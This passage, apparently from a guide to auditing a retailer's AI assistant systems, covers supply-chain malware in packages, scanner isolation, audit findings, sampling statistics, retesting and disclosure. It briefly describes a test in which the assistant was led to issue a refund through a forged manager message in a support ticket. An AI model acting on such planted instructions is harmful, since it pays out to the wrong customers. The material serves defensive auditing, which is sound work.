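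Most scans can run without a network connection. A vulnerability scanner needs an up-to-date database, but the auditor can download it beforehand and then disconnect the machine. Some tests need a connection, such as checking whether a leaked key still works, and for those the auditor allows only the necessary addresses. Before the first scan, the auditor tries to open an outside website from the machine to confirm that access is blocked.

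Many audit teams test a scanner on a file with a known flaw. This is a good way to detect a broken scanner, but it wouldn't have exposed the malicious `trivy-action`, which stole secrets before running a genuine scan. Isolating the scanner limits the damage even if nobody notices the tampering.

The auditor also has to avoid running malware while checking for it. LiteLLM suggested the command `pip show litellm` for checking which version a machine had. That command normally starts Python in the environment it examines, and on a machine with version 1.82.8, starting Python ran the malware. Any scanner that runs inside the same Python environment has this problem. It is safer to use another machine to search a copy of the disk for the file `litellm_init.pth`.

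### Automatic updates or pinned versions

Pinning protects Larkfield from malicious new releases, but without automatic updates Larkfield can be left with old flaws that attackers already know about. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the latest version automatically, and those were the ones at risk. Larkfield's PyTorch 2.5.1 still has a critical flaw that PyTorch's developers fixed long ago in a later version.

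A waiting period avoids much of the conflict. PyPI recommends setting package installers to ignore releases less than a few days old, so that other people have time to find malware. For uv, a popular installer, the setting is:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

`P3D` means three days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages within about two and a half hours in March and the Telnyx ones within four hours. LiteLLM's October release was gone from PyPI in less than two hours. A three-day wait would have avoided all of them.

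Waiting wouldn't have protected anyone from the altered Trivy tags, because the attackers replaced old versions and gave the new commits old dates. Only a hash protects against that. Waiting also depends on someone else finding the malware in time. If the March malware hadn't crashed a computer, it might have stayed on PyPI for much longer, as the malicious Paperclip skills did on their registry.

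Waiting can be harmful when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. CISA's shortest deadline is three days, so a three-day wait would use up all of it. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

Larkfield should therefore pin every package and build step by hash. Pinning packages this way requires a lock file that includes hashes. The output of `pip freeze`, a common substitute, lists only names and versions. Larkfield should then let one of these tools propose updates. Ordinary updates can wait three days. Fixes for flaws that affect Larkfield should skip the wait, but an engineer still has to read the changes and run the build in an environment without publishing keys before approving them.

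This arrangement only works if someone handles the proposals. Larkfield's build system has 38 unread proposals, the oldest from February, and one of them would have upgraded PyTorch. The auditor recommends naming an engineer to review them every week and a deputy to cover holidays.

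## Reporting findings and what was not tested

Larkfield's managers will use the auditor's report to decide what to repair first. They also need to know what the auditor didn't test, because they may otherwise assume that any part of the system without a finding is safe.

### Writing a finding that someone can act on

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets standards for audits of government programmes, and its format for findings also suits a private company. Under GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, a finding has up to four elements: the criterion (the required state), the condition (the actual state), the cause of the difference, and its actual or possible effect. A security finding also needs evidence, a remedy, an owner and a deadline. This is the finding for the order server:

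| Part | Order server finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The order server identifies every program that calls it, and refunds an order only to the customer who placed it. Larkfield agreed to this before the audit. |
| Condition | The server accepts refund requests from any program on the office network and doesn't check who placed the order. |
| Evidence | On 4 December 2026 the auditor obtained two refunds on a test copy, one by a direct request from a staff laptop and one through a false message from a manager in a ticket. The live server runs the same code and settings. |
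| Cause | Engineers designed the server to run on the assistant's own machine. Nobody reviewed its security when they moved it to the office network. |
| Consequence | An employee, or a customer who can write a ticket, could trigger refunds on other people's orders. One of the 412 refunds in the last 30 days has no matching conversation, but the log doesn't show who requested it. |
| Remedy | Turn off automatic refunds. Give each calling program its own key and make the server check who placed the order. Require a security review whenever a service moves. |
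| Owner | The head of payments engineering, by name |
| Deadline | Refunds off the same day, the repair by 18 December 2026, the review rule by 15 January 2027 |

The last part of the remedy addresses the cause. If Larkfield repaired only the order server, it could make the same mistake with the next service it moves.

GAO notes that early communication can matter when a problem is urgent, so the auditor reported this one on 4 December instead of waiting for the full report. The engineers should also see a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, recommends letting the audited company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

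### Separating scanner reports from confirmed findings

A reader can easily mistake a scanner's output for a list of proven faults. In their study of MCP servers, Zha and colleagues avoid this by labelling reports and confirmed findings separately. They also use a weaker label, "candidate", for a plausible attack path that doesn't have an attack plan yet.

Larkfield's report needs similar labels. Gitleaks produced 63 matches, but the auditor confirmed only three working keys. A summary that reported "63 leaked keys" would alarm the board and make the engineers distrust the rest of the report.

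The auditor should list rejected reports separately from unresolved ones, because an unresolved report may still be correct. For a rejected report, the auditor gives the evidence against it, such as the test in which Larkfield's inference server never called PyTorch's vulnerable function. For an unresolved one, the auditor explains what prevented the test and who could fix that.

### Stating a clean result

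"No malware found" could describe a thorough search or a scanner that crashed on its first file. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose recording, for every important piece of audit evidence, whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They describe a verification provider whose tool stopped reading web responses at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, the tool had read exactly that much, so the recorded hash might cover only the beginning of the response. Such a hash can be correct and even signed without being evidence about the rest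 of the response.

A clean result for Larkfield's packages could read:

> On 4 December 2026 the auditor scanned the 204 third-party packages in the current inference image for malware. The scan finished for 201 packages and flagged none of them. It failed on the other three, which contain compiled programs, and the auditor did not examine them any other way. The scan did not cover earlier images or engineers' laptops. An appendix gives the image's hash, the scanner's version and settings, and the date of its detection rules.

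The auditor should also include the scanner's measured detection rate if there is one, along with the kind of files used to measure it. Managers can then decide whether to pay for a manual check of the three unread packages.

### What a clean random sample shows

Larkfield can scan everything it has, but a company with 40,000 model files might ask an auditor to examine a random sample of 300. If none of the 300 is malicious, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% (3 ÷ 300) of the whole collection is malicious.

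The rule comes from the chance of drawing a clean sample. If a share *p* of the files is malicious and the test catches every malicious file, the chance that all 300 files pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, and lower when *p* is higher.

Real tests miss some malicious files. ModelScan flagged about 83% of the malicious files in the DITTO benchmark, counting the ones it couldn't read as misses. At that detection rate, the chance of a clean result is (1 − 0.83*p*)³⁰⁰, and the limit rises to about 1.2%. In a collection of 40,000 files, that would allow up to 480 malicious ones. A sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 0.12%, or 48 files. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that proving a population free of infection with certainty would require a perfect test on every individual,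 and the same is true of malware in files.

The rule doesn't work if the auditor picks the files in some other way. The 300 most popular models may have had more scrutiny than the rest, and the 300 newest may all come from two publishers. The rule also fails if the auditor leaves out files that the scanner can't read, because attackers can make files unreadable on purpose. An auditor may have good reasons to examine the riskiest files first, but shouldn't then report the result as if the sample were random. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists separate formulas for risk-based and representative samples.

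The rule is also of little use against an attacker who needs only one file. Suppose someone has altered the one model that handles payments in a collection of 10,000. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and if the scanner catches 83% of malicious files, the chance of detecting it is 2.5%. The 1.2% limit would still be correct, because only 0.01% of the files are malicious, but it wouldn't help the company. The attacker may also have tested the file against the scanner beforehand, in which case the 83% doesn't apply. The auditor should check every file that could cause serious harm and sample only the others.

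### Estimating what two tools both missed

If two tools search the same servers, the overlap in their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. In the comparison by Zha and colleagues, SCAN-MCP found 105 confirmed single-tool flaws and AI-Infra-Guard found 70. Both found 27 of the same flaws, for a total of 148 distinct flaws.

AI-Infra-Guard therefore found 27 of SCAN-MCP's 105 flaws, or about 26%. If it also found 26% of all the flaws, the total is 70 ÷ 0.26. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

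estimated total = 105 × 70 ÷ 27 ≈ 272

By this estimate, both tools missed about 124 flaws. Zha and colleagues published the overlaps but not the estimate, which is a new calculation from their figures. The same calculation with SCAN-MCP and two other methods gives very different totals:

| Method paired with SCAN-MCP | Flaws it found | Also found by SCAN-MCP | Found by either | Estimated total |
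|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 110 | 129 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 148 | 272 |
| Language model alone | 58 | 14 | 149 | 435 |

The Semgrep estimate must be too low, because SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard found 148 flaws between them. Chance can't easily explain the spread among the three estimates, because the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 200 to 330 for the AI-Infra-Guard pairing, and the other two estimates fall outside it.

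The method assumes that finding a flaw with one tool doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. Tools that use similar rules tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

The estimate also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both tools find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, the estimate will again be too low. It leaves out flaws that neither tool can detect, because they don't affect the overlap.

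A test of secret scanners in *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala et al., 2026) shows how far the Lincoln-Petersen estimate can fall below the true total. The test used a list of 194 real credentials in one organisation's web applications. TruffleHog found 71 of them, and SecretFinder found 63, all of which TruffleHog also found. The estimated total is therefore 71 × 63 ÷ 63 = 71, which implies that the two tools together missed nothing, but they missed 123. Gorijala and colleagues had given both tools the same six extra search rules, which probably made the results more alike.

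Adding more tools may not help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that estimates of this kind need at least four inspectors when people review software documents. But the nine scanners that Gorijala and colleagues ran still missed 43 of the 194 credentials between them. One of the nine, SecretSifter, found every credential that the other eight found. Gorijala developed SecretSifter, so its lead needs independent confirmation, but the other tools clearly have gaps in their coverage.

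False alarms push the estimate up. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, tested the method by estimating how often parts of a very large computer-checked proof refer to parts in other files. They compared a text search with a complete record of 74,660 such references. About 18% of the search's matches were wrong, and the estimate was 22% too high. Its 95% range, 90,654 to 91,930, was narrow but excluded the true count, so a narrow range is no evidence that an estimate is accurate.

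An auditor should therefore use only confirmed findings. Including all the single-tool reports from SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard would make the calculation 130 × 191 ÷ 27, or about 920, if the tools had no false alarms in common. The auditor must also recognise when two tools describe the same flaw in different words, because a missed match makes the overlap too small.

An auditor could fairly report that two tools found 148 flaws across the 100 servers in this comparison, and that estimates of the total number of flaws vary too much to give a reliable figure. An auditor who needs a detection rate can plant harmless test flaws and count how many each tool finds. That rate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

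### Retesting the repairs

A closed ticket shows only that somebody believes a repair is finished. After the incident with the malicious embedding model, Larkfield's staff closed the ticket for replacing keys while two of the old keys still worked. The auditor should repeat the original test on the repaired system, then try variations. For example, if an engineer blocked only the exact wording of the message in which the auditor posed as a manager, a reworded message would still obtain a refund.

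Suppose the audit produces 20 recommendations, and by the end of January Larkfield's managers mark 18 (90%) as complete. The auditor retests them, and 15 pass, so Larkfield has carried out 75% of the recommendations. Even that figure could be misleading if the refund check is one of the five still unfinished, so the follow-up report should list each open item with its consequence and new deadline.

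If Larkfield accepts a risk instead of fixing it, a manager with the authority to make that decision should sign it and set a review date. The auditor counts the recommendation as declined, not complete.

In its latest *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), GAO requires auditors planning a new audit to ask which earlier recommendations management has carried out, and to evaluate whether management has corrected the problems that matter most. The standards cover performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. They don't bind Larkfield, but a private auditor can follow the same practice. Published figures on how many recommendations companies carry out after AI security audits are hard to find, so Larkfield has no good benchmark for its 75%.

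### Deciding when to audit again

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach conditions to their conclusions and withdraw a conclusion when its conditions no longer hold. Larkfield's clean package scan, for instance, applies to one container image and expires when the build pipeline produces the next one. These events should lead to new tests:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
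| Larkfield changes the language model or its converted file | The file's source, template and length, and the model's behaviour with the adapter |
| A tool server gains a tool or permission | Combinations of tools across all three servers |
| Someone who can publish releases leaves or changes jobs | Accounts, keys and release approvals |
| The maker of a component or scanner reports a break-in | Every build and audit result that relied on the affected version |
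| Larkfield confirms an intrusion | Everything the intruder could read or change |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | The components it could affect, even if they passed before |

Most of these events call for a few targeted tests, not a full audit. Larkfield should assign someone to watch for them, because an auditor who visits once a year won't know that an engineer added a tool in March.

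Continuous checks can catch routine changes much sooner, because a program can compare file hashes, tool lists and permissions every day with little effort. But it only checks what someone has programmed it to check. A daily check of the order server's tool list would never reveal that the server pays refunds to the wrong people, because the list doesn't change. Automated checks can also stop working without anyone noticing.

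A periodic audit can address both weaknesses, because the auditor can look for new kinds of problems and test the automated checks by making a harmless change that should raise an alarm, such as adding a word to a tool's description. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining continuous monitoring, reviews after major changes, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. Larkfield could run automated checks daily, review the events in the table as they happen, and pay for a full audit once a year.

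### Who pays the auditor

Larkfield chose and pays its outside auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep Larkfield happy. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement can turn audits into "rubber stamping". Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

A small retailer like Larkfield probably can't change how the industry pays for audits, but it can reduce the pressure on its own auditor. The board, rather than the engineering department, can hire the auditor and receive the report directly. The contract can fix the fee in advance and let the auditor record any test Larkfield refuses to allow. Larkfield should also avoid an auditor who hopes to sell it the repairs.

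An audit's independence depends on more than who pays for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Larkfield's audit gets a 2 for control because the auditor is an outside organisation that Larkfield pays, and a 3 for shared components because the auditor reproduced the main findings by hand. But many of the findings rely on ordinary logs that Larkfield's administrators could change, so the audit gets a 1 for evidence and a 1 overall.

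The separate grades are more useful than the total, because an internal team with the same logs would also score 1 overall, even though the outside auditor is clearly more independent of Larkfield's managers. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, so it shouldn't be used to judge any actual audit team.

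Their question about shared components matters when auditors use AI. If several reviewers run on the same model, they may all miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* reviewers provide, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. An auditor who uses a language model to read agent skills should therefore get a second opinion from a different model family or a person.

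### How good outside audits of AI systems are

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. They found that most assessors had only the access of an ordinary user, and that public reports often left out details of the methods. Assessors almost always worked under confidential contracts, and companies largely controlled the terms of the work. Conventional security audits and certificates were well established, but protections for model weights and defences against AI-specific attacks received much less outside scrutiny. Several of the report's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the growth of such audits.

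In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified. About two-thirds of these proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't explain the auditor's position or qualifications. The system's own developers took part in 46.6% of the audits. The review covers AI audits in general, not just security audits, and its search ended in November 2024.

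Neither study measured how many security flaws an outside auditor misses. A campsite chain that wants to use Larkfield's assistant therefore can't infer much from knowing that an audit took place. It should ask which components the auditor examined, how long the work took, which tests did not finish and who confirmed the findings.

### What a supplier may withhold

Larkfield has good reasons to withhold working attack instructions, customers' data and details of unrepaired flaws from the campsite chain. It should still disclose the audit's dates, scope and exclusions, the number of open findings at each severity level, and the repair deadlines. Without those, the chain can't tell a narrow audit from a thorough one.

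Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a version with sensitive parts removed. The auditor should approve that version, because a company could remove embarrassing findings along with the sensitive details. As a precedent, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an uncensored version of an Anthropic safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable.

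### Reporting newly discovered flaws

Some findings affect people outside Larkfield. Its engineers can remove the `status_page` parameter from their copy of the parcel-tracking server, but everyone else who uses the volunteer project still has the flaw. The auditor should report it privately to the maintainers, with the affected version, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested repair. The auditor and maintainers then request a CVE number, so that scanners can find other affected copies, and agree on a publication date that leaves time to release a fix. Many researchers allow about 90 days, but a shorter period makes sense if attackers are already using the flaw.

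Maintainers may not reply, or may disagree that there is a problem, as the vendor of the browser-control server did at first. Zha and colleagues also send confirmed findings to the marketplaces that list the affected servers. These marketplaces can warn users or remove a listing if a maintainer has abandoned the project.

Malware needs a different procedure. The auditor should send the report on the malicious embedding model to the site that hosts the file, and include the file's hash so that staff there can look for copies under other names. The auditor shouldn't contact the publisher first, because the publisher may be the attacker and could destroy evidence.

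Larkfield's contract with the auditor has to allow these reports. A standard confidentiality clause could stop the auditor from telling anyone about a flaw in someone else's software, so the two sides should agree on an exception before the audit begins. The auditor can report the flaw in the parcel-tracking server without naming Larkfield.
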